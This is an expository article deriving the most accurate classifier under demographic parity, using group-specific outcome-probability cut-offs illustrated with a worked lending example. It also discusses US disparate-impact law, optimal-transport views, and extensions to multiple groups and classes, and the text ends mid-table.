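# The most accurate classifier under demographic parity: thresholds, weights, and errors in their estimates

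## Equal selection rates and what they cost in accuracy

Binary classification sorts cases into two classes, as when a bank approves or rejects loan applicants or an employer decides which candidates to interview. A classifier is any rule that makes such a decision from what the decision-maker knows about a person. In fair classification, a branch of machine learning, people also belong to groups, by race or sex for example, and the classifier has to keep some quantity equal or nearly equal across those groups. The simplest such quantity is the share of each group that gets the positive decision, and demographic parity requires these shares to match. Meeting this requirement usually reduces accuracy, by an amount that depends a good deal on how the decision-maker goes about it. Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban (2024), in *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-,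 In-, and Post-processing*, define the "fair Bayes-optimal classifier" as the rule with the lowest error rate among all those that stay within a given limit on the disparity. "Bayes-optimal" means that no classifier within that limit could do better, even if its designer knew the true probabilities.

### The most accurate rule without a constraint

Each person has features x (such as a loan applicant's income, debts and payment history), a group a, which is 0 or 1, and an outcome Y, which is 1 if the applicant would repay and 0 otherwise. The lender sees x and a when it decides, but not Y. At best, it can know the outcome probability ηₐ(x), which is the chance that a person in group a with features x has Y = 1. If ηₐ(x) = 0.7, about 70 of every 100 such people would repay, but the lender cannot tell from the features which ones.

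A classifier's error rate is the share of all people it misclassifies, either by approving someone who would default or by rejecting someone who would have repaid. This measure counts the two mistakes equally, though few lenders would, because a default usually costs more than a lost customer. Zeng and colleagues extend their results to unequal costs, but equal costs keep the arithmetic simple.

The most accurate rule selects a person when the outcome probability is above 1/2, and the proof takes a few lines. Fix one kind of applicant, with outcome probability η. If the lender approves these applicants, it is wrong about those who default, a proportion 1 − η. If it rejects them, it is wrong about those who would have repaid, a proportion η. Approval has the smaller error exactly when η > 1/2. Tossing a coin does not help: a lender that approves with probability f has an error of

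f(1 − η) + (1 − f)η = η + f(1 − 2η),

which is a straight line in f and so has its lowest point at one end, f = 1 when η is above 1/2 and f = 0 when it is below. At exactly 1/2 every choice is equally good. The overall error rate is the average of these errors over all kinds of applicant, and a rule that attains the minimum for each kind separately also attains the minimum average. Zeng, Dobriban and Cheng (2022), in *Bayes-Optimal Classifiers under Group Fairness*, put the result in words: within each group, the most accurate classifier predicts the likelier class. Group membership may help the lender to work out η, but the cut-off is 1/2 for everybody.

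Reversing the most accurate decision for a person with outcome probability η raises the chance of an error on that person by |2η − 1|. Rejecting an applicant who has a 0.9 chance of repaying raises the chance of error from 0.1 to 0.9, while approving one with a 0.45 chance raises it only from 0.45 to 0.55. A classifier's excess error over the best rule is the average of |2η − 1| across the whole population, counting zero for everyone whose decision stays the same. Chen (2022), in *A short note on the algorithmic fairness*, writes this average as an integral over the people between the old cut-off and the new one, with each group weighted by its share of the population. Reversals near η = 1/2 add little error, so the accuracy lost to parity depends on how far the reversed cases are from 1/2 as well as on how many there are.

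### Demographic parity and its tolerance

A group's selection rate is the proportion of its members who receive a positive decision from the classifier. The disparity, D, is the selection rate of group 1 minus that of group 0, and demographic parity means D = 0. Chen points out that exact equality is restrictive and can badly damage performance, so in practice a designer sets a tolerance, δ, and accepts any classifier whose disparity lies between −δ and δ. If the unconstrained rule's disparity is already in that range, the rule needs no correction.

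Demographic parity is defined using only decisions and groups, whereas two criteria often discussed with it use the outcome Y. Equal opportunity requires equal selection rates only among people whose outcome is positive, so applicants who would repay have the same chance of approval in either group. Calibration within groups applies to scores rather than decisions. It requires that, in each group, 30% of the people with a score of 0.3 have the positive outcome, and likewise for every other score.

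### A lender with two groups of applicants

Suppose group 1 makes up 80% of a lender's applicants, and their repayment probabilities are spread evenly from 0.2 to 1. Group 0 makes up the other 20%, with probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 0.8. On average, 60% of group 1 and 40% of group 0 repay. The lender knows every applicant's probability exactly, so any loss of accuracy comes from the fairness requirement alone. It approves everyone whose probability is above 0.5.

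In group 1, applicants with repayment probabilities from 0.5 to 1 are approved. This interval covers 0.5 of the group's total range of 0.8, so it contains 62.5% of the group. The approved applicants have an average repayment probability of 0.75, so 25% of them default. The rejected 37.5% have an average of 0.35, so 35% of them would have repaid. Group 0 is the mirror image, with 37.5% approved, of whom 35% default, and 62.5% rejected, of whom 25% would have repaid.

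| | Group 1 | Group 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of applicants | 80% | 20% |
| Repayment rate | 60% | 40% |
| Approved with a cut-off of 0.5 | 62.5% | 37.5% |
| Approved, but default | 15.625% | 13.125% |
| Rejected, but would have repaid | 13.125% | 15.625% |
| Error rate | 28.75% | 28.75% |

The disparity is 0.25 although the error rates are identical. Rejections of people who would have repaid make up a larger share of the errors in group 0 than in group 1. The rule also fails equal opportunity, since it approves about 78% of the future repayers in group 1 and about 61% of those in group 0. The scores are perfectly calibrated because they are the true probabilities.

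To bring group 0 up to 62.5%, the lender has to approve another quarter of that group. If it picks them at random from the rejected applicants, their average repayment probability is 0.25, so each approval adds an average of 0.5 expected errors and the overall error rate rises from 28.75% to 31.25%. If it instead picks the rejected applicants most likely to repay, whose probabilities are between 0.3 and 0.5, each approval adds an average of only 0.2 and the overall rate rises to 29.75%. Both methods meet parity exactly, but random selection raises the error rate two and a half times as much.

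The error rate also rises faster as the gap closes. Lowering group 0's approval threshold to a probability of 0.4 halves the disparity, to 0.125, and adds a quarter of a percentage point to the overall error rate. Closing the remaining half adds three quarters of a point, because the lender must then approve applicants whose probabilities are further below 1/2. Zeng and colleagues prove that, for demographic parity and a family of related measures, the lowest achievable error rate is a convex function of the permitted disparity, so each further reduction of the same size adds at least as much error as the last. The lender could also close part of the gap by approving fewer people in group 1, and the combination that adds the least error determines the threshold for each group.

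### When outcome rates differ

The main objection to demographic parity is that it rules out even a perfect predictor whenever the groups have different outcome rates. If a lender knew in advance who would repay and approved exactly those people, 60% of group 1 and 40% of group 0, its disparity would be 0.20.

This lender must make errors on purpose to reach parity. If it approves the same proportion s of both groups, it errs on at least |0.6 − s| of group 1 and |0.4 − s| of group 0. The groups have weights of 0.8 and 0.2, so the total error is smallest at s = 0.6, where it equals 0.04. Every decision for group 1 is then correct, but one in five members of group 0 gets a loan that the lender knows will end in default. In general, the unavoidable error is the smaller group's share of the population times the difference in outcome rates between the groups, and more data does not reduce it.

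In this example, better prediction increases the accuracy lost to parity. The uncertain lender can reach parity by giving up at most one percentage point of accuracy, because it has many borderline applicants whose decisions it can reverse with little expected loss. The all-knowing lender loses more because it has no borderline applicants, so every reversal is a certain mistake.

A similar objection appears in legal argument. Justice Clarence Thomas of the US Supreme Court has criticised the assumption that an institution must have caused any racial disparity within it, since the disparity may be "a reflection of disparities that exist outside of it". The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, quoted him with approval in its August 2026 *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and “Unfair Discrimination” Claims*.

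One reply is that the recorded rates of 60% and 40% may be wrong in a way that differs between groups. Suppose that 60% of group 0 would really repay, but a third of those people are recorded as defaulters, perhaps because debt collectors in their neighbourhoods report a late instalment as a default. The recorded rate is then 40%. A perfect predictor of the record would reject a third of the good borrowers in group 0, while a perfect predictor of actual repayment would satisfy parity with no errors. The 2026 *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections*, from the attorneys general of 14 states, defends the law on unequal effects partly on such grounds, as a means of reaching hidden or unintentional bias.

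This reply is only as strong as the evidence that the records are biased. If the true rate in group 0 were 50%, exact parity would overcorrect. We can't determine the true rate from the records, because they may be biased, and the same problem affects any classifier fitted or tested on them.

A poor selection tool can produce the same disparity as a poor record, but it is a different fault. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026), who chaired the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) from 2021 to 2025, describes how the agency won relief for women whom a trucking company had refused to hire as drivers because of a test. The company had no evidence that the test was related to the job, and many of the women had already done such work successfully. Replacing a test like that can reduce both the disparity and the error rate.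 The trade-off between parity and accuracy applies in full only to a classifier that already makes the best use of the available information.

Another reply is that equal access is worth having for its own sake, even though the outcome rates differ. A city that allots places on a training course may want every district to get its share whatever the forecast completion rates. The city need not object that parity rules out the perfect predictor, because it never adopted parity to improve accuracy and can weigh the extra errors against the value of access. This reply is more convincing when the errors do little harm to the people selected. An unsuccessful interview takes up a candidate's afternoon, but a loan default can hurt the borrower as much as the lender, and about 60% of the extra applicants approved with repayment probabilities between 0.3 and 0.5 will default. The case for equal access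 as an end in itself therefore looks weaker in lending than in most of the other settings where people propose it.

### Selection rates in US law

Selection rates matter legally in the United States because of disparate impact, a doctrine under which a practice that disadvantages one group more than another can be unlawful, even without intent to discriminate, if the decision-maker cannot justify it. The Supreme Court recognised the doctrine for employment in *Griggs v. Duke Power* in 1971, and Congress reaffirmed it in 1991. For decades the usual numerical screen was the four-fifths test in the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which federal agencies issued in 1978. Under this test, a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate generally counted as evidence of adverse impact. If the loan example were about hiring, a cut-off of 0.5 would fail, because the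 groups' selection rates of 37.5% and 62.5% have a ratio of 0.6. Raising group 0's rate to 50% would pass and would lower accuracy by a quarter of a percentage point. The test demands less than demographic parity, and failing it does not settle a case. As Burrows stresses, the law forbids only unjustified disparities, and an employer may keep a job-related requirement if no less discriminatory alternative exists.

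Critics reply that disparate-impact doctrine pushes decision-makers into treating individuals unequally. The FTC argues that the only reliable protection against a claim is to balance outcomes by race. Separate cut-offs for each racial group openly treat individuals unequally, since two applicants with the same outcome probability can get different decisions. Title VII, the federal employment-discrimination law, has barred employers since 1991 from using different cut-off scores by race or sex on employment tests. An executive order of April 2025 told federal agencies to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible. In June 2026 the Justice Department concluded that the Uniform Guidelines were unlawful and unconstitutional, and the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees federal hiring, deleted references to them from its regulations. In August the FTC gave up disparate-impact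 claims, including those under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which covers lending. It kept claims of intentional discrimination, to which a lender with openly race-based cut-offs would be exposed. On 8 December the EEOC voted 2–1 to rescind the Guidelines' selection standards, including the four-fifths test, according to TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule*. The statutes still stand. American Banker's *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* notes that Title VII expressly contains the doctrine and that neither an agency nor the president can repeal it. The 14 State Attorneys General, whose states include California, Illinois and New York, maintain that unjustified disparate impact remains unlawful and that their civil rights laws remain enforceable.

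## Deriving the most accurate rule when group membership is known

Lowering group 0's cut-off to 0.3 brings the loan example to parity and reduces accuracy by one percentage point. Raising group 1's cut-off to 0.7 instead would reduce it by four points, and the best combination of the two changes loses less accuracy than either alone. A lender that knows each applicant's group, and is allowed to use it in the decision, can find that combination with a short calculation.

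It takes hardly any calculation to show that the most accurate rule under demographic parity applies a cut-off on the outcome probability in each group, and that the cut-offs may differ. In *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017) asked which defendants a court should detain before trial if it must detain the same proportion of every racial group. Whatever that proportion is, the court prevents as much violent crime as possible by detaining the riskiest defendants in each group. Similarly, a lender that approves 50% of a group makes the fewest errors by approving the half most likely to repay. This argument does not determine what the common proportion should be, and their theorem leaves the cut-offs as unspecified constants.

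This step fails for some other fairness criteria, including one that requires the share of approved applicants who go on to repay to be the same in each group. *Fairness vs Performance* (2026), which reviews the known results, notes that the best rule under that criterion may include an upper limit, so that the lender turns away some of a group's strongest applicants. The best rule under demographic parity never needs such a limit.

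### Error and disparity as sums over people

Let f(x, a) be the probability with which the lender approves an applicant who has features x and belongs to group a. Averaging the expected error, η + f(1 − 2η), over all applicants gives the error rate:

R(f) = average of η + average of f · (1 − 2η).

The first term is the error rate of a lender that rejects everybody, which is 56% in the loan example, and the lender's decisions don't affect it. Each approval adds 1 − 2η to the total.

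The disparity has the same form. Group 1's approval rate is the average of f within group 1, which equals the average of f/p₁ over all applicants if members of group 0 count as zero. Subtracting the matching expression for group 0 gives

D(f) = average of f · w, where w = 1/p₁ in group 1 and −1/p₀ in group 0.

The weight is w = (2a − 1)/pₐ, where 2a − 1 is +1 for group 1 and −1 for group 0. In the loan example, the weights are 1.25 for group 1 and −5 for group 0. An approval in group 0 changes the disparity four times as much as an approval in group 1, because group 0 is a quarter the size of group 1.

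Both expressions are linear in f, meaning each applicant's contribution is proportional to their chance of approval and does not depend on anyone else's. Zeng and colleagues call any disparity with this property a linear disparity measure. Equal opportunity also qualifies, with a different weight, so the two derivations below also apply to it.

### A price on disparity

Suppose the unconstrained rule favours group 1 by more than the tolerance. Instead of forbidding the excess outright, imagine charging the lender a price t for every unit of disparity, on top of its errors. This is the method of Lagrange multipliers, and the lender now minimises

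R(f) + t · D(f) = constant + average of f · (1 − 2η + t·w).

No applicant's term depends on the others, so the lender can minimise each term separately. It should approve when the bracket is negative, that is, when 2η − 1 > t·w. Substituting the weight and solving for η gives

approve when ηₐ(x) > Tₐ = 1/2 + (2a − 1)t/(2pₐ),

or, written out for the two groups,

T₁ = 1/2 + t/(2p₁) and T₀ = 1/2 − t/(2p₀).

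When t is zero, the rule is the unconstrained one. As t rises, group 1's cut-off rises and group 0's falls, so group 1's approval rate cannot rise, group 0's cannot fall, and the disparity cannot increase. The error rate grows because both cut-offs move away from 1/2. The lender should therefore choose the smallest t that brings the disparity down to δ. If the unconstrained rule is already within the tolerance, t is zero. If it favours group 0 by more than δ, t is negative and the same formulas apply.

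Anyone may wonder whether the best rule under a price is also the best rule under a limit. Let f* be the best rule at a price t > 0, and suppose that its disparity is exactly δ. For any other rule f whose disparity is at most δ, optimality at that price means R(f) + t·D(f) ≥ R(f*) + t·δ. Rearranging gives

R(f) ≥ R(f*) + t · (δ − D(f)) ≥ R(f*),

so no permitted rule has a lower error rate.

Menon and Williamson (2017), in *The cost of fairness in classification*, derived the optimal rule when a penalty on disparity, weighted by a multiplier, replaces the parity constraint. They knew of no earlier work that had done so for approximate parity. When the classifier has the group as an input, their solution is a constant cut-off for each group. The user sets the multiplier by trying values until the balance of accuracy and parity looks acceptable.

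### The Neyman–Pearson argument

Zeng and colleagues derive the same cut-offs from a result about statistical tests that Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson published in 1933. A test uses data to decide whether to reject a hypothesis. Its designer wants the greatest chance of rejecting a false hypothesis while keeping the chance of rejecting a true one at a fixed level, such as 5%. Neyman and Pearson proved that the designer should rank the possible data by how many times likelier they are under the alternative hypothesis than under the one being tested, and reject for the highest-ranked data until the chance of rejecting a true hypothesis reaches the fixed level. A shopper with a fixed budget does something similar by buying whatever gives the most benefit per pound.

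In lending, the benefit of an approval is 2η − 1, and the constraint is a limit on the disparity between groups. Approvals in group 1 increase the disparity, while approvals in group 0 reduce it and so have negative weight. Ranking applicants by the ratio of benefit to weight no longer makes sense when some weights are negative. A generalised version of the lemma avoids the ratio. Under it, the rule approves an applicant whenever φ₀ > c·φ₁, where φ₀ is the benefit, φ₁ is the weight, and c is a constant. Either φ₀ or φ₁ may be negative.

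The proof compares this rule, f*, with any competitor f that stays within the budget. Assume that c is not negative and that f* spends the budget exactly. For each applicant, consider the product

(f* − f) · (φ₀ − c·φ₁).

Where the second factor is positive, f* is 1, so the first factor cannot be negative. Where the second factor is negative, f* is 0, so the first cannot be positive. The product is never below zero, and neither is its average. Multiplying out,

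benefit of f* − benefit of f ≥ c · (spending of f* − spending of f) ≥ 0,

where the last step holds because f* spends the whole budget and f spends no more. Putting φ₀ = 2η − 1, φ₁ = w and c = t into the rule gives the cut-offs T₁ and T₀ again.

The algebra is close to that of the Lagrange argument, but the lemma also gives uniqueness. If nobody's outcome probability lies exactly on a cut-off, any equally accurate rule with the same disparity makes the same decisions, except on a set of people with probability zero. The lemma also covers several constraints at once, each with its own constant.

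*Bayes-Optimal Classifiers under Group Fairness* introduced this proof to the subject in 2022 and related t to the tolerance, so that a designer could choose a permitted disparity and obtain the corresponding rule. Zeng and colleagues now describe it as largely superseded by their later paper, published in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in 2026 with Kevin Jiang as a fourth author. In the 2024 preprint of that paper, they credit explicit formulas for exact fairness to Chzhen and co-workers (2019) and to Schreuder and Chzhen (2021).

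The main theorem in that preprint gives the correct formula for programming the rule, with 2pₐ in the denominator. A corollary for demographic parity omits the 2. With the loan example's value of t, this omission would double both shifts and turn a disparity of 0.25 into one of −0.25.

### The loan example solved

With p₁ = 0.8 and p₀ = 0.2, the cut-offs are T₁ = 0.5 + 0.625t and T₀ = 0.5 − 2.5t. Group 1's probabilities run evenly from 0.2 to 1, so its approval rate is (1 − T₁)/0.8. Group 0's run from 0 to 0.8, so its rate is (0.8 − T₀)/0.8. Subtracting the second from the first gives

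D(t) = 0.25 − 3.90625t,

a straight line that reaches zero at t = 0.064.

| | No constraint | Tolerance of 0.1 | Exact parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjustment, t | 0 | 0.0384 | 0.064 |
| Cut-off for group 1 | 0.5 | 0.524 | 0.54 |
| Cut-off for group 0 | 0.5 | 0.404 | 0.34 |
| Group 1 approved | 62.5% | 59.5% | 57.5% |
| Group 0 approved | 37.5% | 49.5% | 57.5% |
| Overall error rate | 28.75% | 29.038% | 29.55% |

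Exact parity lowers accuracy by 0.8 percentage points, compared with a full point when only group 0's cut-off moves. Among 10,000 applicants, 400 members of group 1 with repayment probabilities between 0.5 and 0.54 lose loans they would otherwise have received, which adds 16 expected errors. In group 0, 400 members with probabilities between 0.34 and 0.5 gain loans, which adds another 64.

The extra errors therefore fall mainly on the smaller group, group 0. Its error rate rises from 28.75% to 31.95%, while group 1's rises only to 28.95%. Of the 400 new borrowers in group 0, about 168 will repay and 232 will default.

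### Why the smaller group's cut-off moves further

Group 0's cut-off moves by 0.16 and group 1's by 0.04. Each group's share times its shift equals t/2, which here is 0.2 × 0.16 = 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.032.

Among 10,000 applicants, the lender can narrow the gap by one percentage point with either 20 more approvals in group 0 or 80 more rejections in group 1. At the final cut-offs, each further approval in group 0 would add 0.32 expected errors and each further rejection in group 1 would add 0.08, so either option would add 6.4. The two totals must be equal at the optimum, because otherwise the lender could rely more on the option that adds fewer errors and less on the other, reducing total errors without changing the disparity.

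The adjustment becomes very uneven when one group is tiny. If group 0 were 1% of applicants, with everything else unchanged, exact parity would require cut-offs near 0.302 for group 0 and 0.502 for group 1. If the groups were equal in size, their cut-offs would move equally far from 0.5, to 0.4 and 0.6.

The parameter t is also the accuracy lost, at the margin, per unit of disparity removed. Reversing the decision for a person on a group's cut-off adds |2η − 1| = t/pₐ expected errors and moves the disparity by 1/pₐ in the same units, so the ratio of added errors to change in disparity is t in both groups. In the loan example, removing the last percentage point of disparity to reach exact parity therefore lowers accuracy by about 0.064 percentage points. *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* (2026) states the same rule and calls t the "optimal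 dual parameter", the usual term in optimisation for such a rate.

The curve of lowest achievable error against permitted disparity δ is convex because a smaller δ needs a larger t. In the loan example, the extra error is 0.128 × (0.25 − δ)². Cutting the disparity from 0.25 to 0.1 raises the error by 0.288 percentage points, and cutting it from 0.1 to zero raises the error by another 0.512, even though the reduction is smaller.

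The curve of lowest error rate against disparity is convex even when the probabilities are not evenly spread. If a lender tosses a fair coin for each applicant to choose between the best rule for a disparity of 0.2 and the best rule for zero, the mixed rule has a disparity of 0.1 and an error rate halfway between the two, because error and disparity are both linear. The best rule for 0.1 has an error rate at least as low, so the curve never rises above the straight line between any two of its points.

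### What is explicit and what needs a search

The rule uses two cut-offs on opposite sides of 1/2, with their distances from 1/2 in a known ratio. The value of t generally has no explicit formula, because it depends on how many people in each group have probabilities near the cut-offs. The loan example could be solved in one line only because its probabilities are evenly spread.

Finding t is still easy, because the disparity never increases as t rises. For exact parity, t is also at most the smaller group's share of the population. At t = p₀, group 0's cut-off is zero, so every member with any chance of repaying gets a loan and group 1 cannot have the higher rate. At t = p₁, group 1's cut-off is 1 and nobody in that group gets a loan. In the loan example, the search starts with the interval from 0 to 0.2. The midpoint, 0.1, gives a disparity of −0.14, so it is too large. The next midpoint,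 0.05, gives a disparity of 0.055, so it is too small. Ten halvings leave an interval about 0.0002 wide.

Many statistical models produce log-odds, log(η/(1 − η)), instead of probabilities. *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off* (2026) converts the cut-offs to that scale, where the parity cut-offs of 0.54 and 0.34 become 0.16 and −0.66. The decisions do not change, and t is still the only number to set.

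### People exactly on the cut-off

The derivations so far assume that some t produces a disparity of exactly δ. This assumption can fail if many people share the same outcome probability, because the disparity then jumps when a cut-off passes that probability.

The all-knowing lender, for whom every probability is 0 or 1, is the clearest case. At any t below 0.2, it approves exactly the people who will repay, and the disparity is 0.2. Just above 0.2, group 0's cut-off drops below zero, the whole group gets loans, and the disparity jumps to −0.4. No pair of plain cut-offs gives parity. At t = 0.2, the cut-off is exactly zero, and the 60% of group 0 who will default sit on it. Approving or rejecting them gives the same total penalty for error and disparity, so the lender can approve a third of them by lottery. Group 0's approval rate is then 60%, like group 1's, and the error is 4%, the minimum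 for an all-knowing lender under parity.

*Bayes-Optimal Classifiers under Group Fairness* includes this lottery in the formula. People above the cut-off get a loan, and people exactly on it get one with a probability that depends on their group. The later paper by Zeng and colleagues uses plain cut-offs in its main text, by assuming that the outcome probabilities have a density, and treats the general case in an appendix. Corbett-Davies and colleagues make a similar assumption and argue that it is mild because smoothing the risk scores by an arbitrarily small amount satisfies it. In practice, smoothing is also a lottery, because random noise decides which of two people with the same score ranks higher.

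Ties are common in lending, where a scorecard may sort everyone into ten bands. A lottery within one band treats applicants with the same score differently, which a lender may find hard to explain. The lender can instead put the whole band on one side of the cut-off, which may leave some disparity. If the bands are narrow and the tolerance is above zero, that disparity will often be acceptable.

### The same rule as a problem of moving mass

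*Fair and Optimal Classification via Post-Processing* (Xian, Yin and Zhao, 2022) describes the problem in terms of optimal transport, the study of the most efficient way to move material from one arrangement to another. Each group is like a pile of sand spread along a line from 0 to 1, with one grain per person, placed at that person's outcome probability η. Approving an applicant moves the grain to 1, and rejecting them moves it to 0. The distance to 1 is 1 − η, the chance that an approved applicant defaults, and the distance to 0 is η, the chance that a rejected applicant would have repaid. The total distance moved is therefore the expected number of errors.

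Approving an applicant can be seen as moving their probability of repayment to 1, and rejecting them as moving it to 0. If a share s of a group must be approved, the average distance moved is smallest when the lender approves the applicants with the highest probabilities, which is the cut-off rule. This smallest average distance is the Wasserstein-1 distance between the group's original distribution of probabilities and the distribution with a share s at 1 and the rest at 0. Under parity, every group must end with the same distribution, so the lender looks for the one with the smallest average distance from all the groups, weighting each group by its share of applicants. This is a barycentre problem. In the loan example, the best common distribution has 57.5% of applicants at 1. Group 1's distance to it is 0.2895 and group 0's is 0.3195, and weighting them by 0.8 and 0.2 gives the error rate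 of 29.55%.

This view gives the minimum error without using cut-offs. Xian and colleagues prove the formula for any number of groups and classes and for any tolerance. The error that parity adds depends on the full distribution of repayment probabilities in each group, and it is zero if the two distributions are identical. For a lender who can predict every outcome with certainty, parity adds no error exactly when the groups have equal outcome rates. For an uncertain lender, equal rates are not enough. Suppose that in group 1 half of the applicants have a repayment probability of 0.9 and half have 0.1, while in group 0 80% have 0.6 and 20% have 0.1. Half of each group repays, yet the unconstrained lender approves 50% of group 1 and 80% of group 0, so parity would increase its error.

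When the scores take only finitely many values, Xian and colleagues compute both the common arrangement and the moves by solving a single linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem for which fast software exists. The solution may approve some applicants with a given score and reject others, again by lottery.

### Unequal costs and limits on the ratio

Suppose the two errors have different costs. Let c be the weight on approving a defaulter and 1 − c the weight on rejecting someone who would have repaid, so that c = 0.75 makes a default three times as costly. The benefit of an approval becomes η − c, the rest of the argument is unchanged, and Zeng and colleagues obtain

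Tₐ = c + (2a − 1)t/pₐ.

The denominator no longer contains a 2 because, at c = 1/2, this weighted cost is half the error rate, which halves t. With c = 0.75 in the loan example, the unconstrained lender approves 31.25% of group 1 and 6.25% of group 0. Exact parity requires t = 0.032, with cut-offs of 0.79 for group 1 and 0.59 for group 0, and both groups then have an approval rate of 26.25%. The shifts are the same 0.04 and 0.16 as before, now measured from 0.75.

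The disparity before correction is also unchanged at 0.25, but the ratio between the two approval rates falls from 0.6 to 0.2. A limit on the difference and a limit on the ratio can therefore give very different impressions of the same lender. The four-fifths test limits the ratio, and here it amounts to requiring

0.8 × (group 1's rate) − (group 0's rate) ≤ 0.

The left side is again a weighted sum over approvals, with weights of 0.8/p₁ and −1/p₀, so the earlier proofs apply. With equal error costs, t is 0.0345, and groups 1 and 0 have cut-offs of 0.517 and 0.414 and approval rates of 60.3% and 48.3%. The extra error is 0.216 points, slightly less than the 0.25 points from meeting the test by raising group 0's rate alone. Group 1's cut-off moves less relative to group 0's than it would under a limit on the difference, because lowering group 1's approval rate by one point now relaxes the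 constraint by only 0.8 of a point.

Menon and Williamson proved that any lower limit on the ratio is equivalent to some limit on a cost-weighted error. They also caution that their convexity proof does not extend to the ratio. A mixture of two rules has the average of their disparities, but not necessarily the average of their ratios.

### More than two groups

With three or more groups, each group has its own adjustment tₐ and cut-off Tₐ = 1/2 + tₐ/(2pₐ). Zeng and colleagues prove that under exact parity the adjustments sum to zero, or equivalently, that the average of the cut-offs, weighted by the groups' shares, is 1/2. Otherwise, the lender could reduce errors by raising or lowering every group's approval rate by the same amount. Raising every rate by one percentage point adds the people just below each cut-off, and their average outcome probability is the weighted average of the cut-offs.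 If that average were above 1/2, approving them would reduce errors, and if it were below 1/2, approving fewer people would.

For example, a lender might have three groups that make up 50%, 30% and 20% of applicants, with repayment probabilities spread evenly from 0.2 to 1, from 0.1 to 0.9 and from 0 to 0.8. Without a constraint, their approval rates are 62.5%, 50% and 37.5%. The most accurate rule under exact parity approves 53.75% of each group, with cut-offs of 0.57, 0.47 and 0.37 and adjustments of 0.07, −0.018 and −0.052. The middle group's cut-off moves too, even though its average repayment probability is exactly 1/2, because the common rate depends on the sizes of the other groups. Under exact parity, the lender still has to find only one unknown, the common approval rate. With a tolerance, the lender has to find several adjustments at once.

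Groups are often defined by several protected features, such as race and sex. Yang, Huang and Chang (2025), in *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features*, distinguish two definitions of parity for this case. Intersectional parity compares every combination of features, such as black women and white men. Independent parity compares the races with one another and the sexes with one another, but not the combinations.

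Suppose the four combinations of race and sex are equally common and a lender approves 70% of white men, 30% of black men, 30% of white women and 70% of black women. Each race and each sex has an approval rate of 50%, so the lender satisfies independent parity exactly, even though approval rates across the four combinations differ by as much as 40 points. Intersectional parity implies independent parity, but not the reverse, and Yang and colleagues treat intersectional parity as the ideal.

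Under the intersectional reading, each combination of features is a group, and the formula covers any number of groups, with a tolerance on either the difference or the ratio. Under the independent reading, the corrections add up, so a black woman's cut-off is 1/2 plus a correction for being black and a correction for being a woman. A drawback of the intersectional version is the number of groups, since five features with three values each make 243. Each correction is divided by the group's share of the population, so very small groups can receive very large corrections, and the lender has fewer past cases from which to judge them.

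### More than two outcomes

Some decisions sort people into more than two classes. A hospital may send patients home, admit them to a ward or put them in intensive care, and demographic parity then requires each of these outcomes to be equally common in every group. A single cut-off cannot express such a rule, so *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses adjusted scores instead. When the group is known, the score for each class is the probability of that class plus a constant that depends on the class and the group, and the decision-maker picks the class with the highest score. With two classes, comparing the scores is the same as comparing η with a cut-off.

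For three classes, Xian and colleagues draw each person as a point in a triangle with one class at each corner. The boundaries between the decisions form a Y, whose position depends on the target share for each class. Parity shifts the Y by a different amount for each group, just as it shifts the two cut-offs in the loan example.

The constants minimise a convex function, so the problem with several classes, like the one with two, has an explicit solution once a computer has found them. Zhang and colleagues do not assume that the probabilities have a density, and their rule may choose at random between classes that tie for the highest score. They also solve a smoothed version of the problem, which rewards the classifier for spreading its choices across classes. The smoothed rule gives each class a probability proportional to the exponential of its adjusted score divided by a smoothing constant.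 These probabilities vary smoothly with the other constants, which makes those constants easier to fit, but the rule loses some accuracy because it sometimes picks a class that does not have the highest score.

A classifier may also return a short list of plausible classes instead of one. *Set to Be Fair* (2025) requires each class to appear on the lists at the same rate in every group, and again finds that the best rule compares class probabilities with cut-offs. Each cut-off has a general part and a correction for the class and group. Adding the same constant to all the corrections leaves every list unchanged, so two programs can report different corrections and still make identical decisions.

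## Deriving the rule when group membership may not be used

A lender cannot use the cut-offs of 0.54 and 0.34 if it does not know an applicant's group or if the law forbids it to act on the group. It can still aim for parity if it has some past data that record the group. Zeng and colleagues study this case, in which the designer knows everybody's group while building the classifier but the finished classifier sees only the features x. They do not address the harder problem in which the past data also lack the group and the designer has to infer it.

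### A cut-off that varies with the features

The lender now needs two probabilities for each kind of applicant. The first is q(x), the probability that a person with features x belongs to group 1. The second is the outcome probability given the features alone,

η(x) = q(x)·η₁(x) + (1 − q(x))·η₀(x),

which averages the two groups' outcome probabilities according to how likely each group is. If members of group 1 with certain features repay 70% of the time, members of group 0 with the same features repay 50% of the time, and the two are equally common, the lender can only treat them all as having a probability of 0.6.

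The error rate has the same form as before, with η(x) in place of ηₐ(x). The disparity needs a little more work, because the lender can't tell whose approval counts towards which group's rate. It does know the proportions. Among applicants with features x, a share q(x) belong to group 1, so their approvals add to group 1's rate in proportion to q(x)/p₁ and to group 0's rate in proportion to (1 − q(x))/p₀. Hence

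D(f) = average of f(x)·w(x), where w(x) = q(x)/p₁ − (1 − q(x))/p₀.

Error and disparity are again weighted sums over approvals, so both earlier proofs apply without change, and the best rule is to

approve when η(x) > 1/2 + (t/2)·w(x).

Since p₀ and p₁ add up to 1, the weight simplifies to w(x) = (q(x) − p₁)/(p₀p₁). If a person is more likely to belong to group 1 than an applicant drawn at random, the weight is positive and the cut-off is above 1/2; if less likely, the weight is negative and the cut-off is below 1/2. If the features reveal the group exactly, q(x) is 1 or 0, the weights become 1/p₁ and −1/p₀, and the formula gives T₁ and T₀ again.

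With the loan example's shares, p₁ = 0.8 and p₀ = 0.2, and with t held at 0.064, the cut-offs are as follows.

| Probability of group 1, q(x) | Weight, w(x) | Cut-off |
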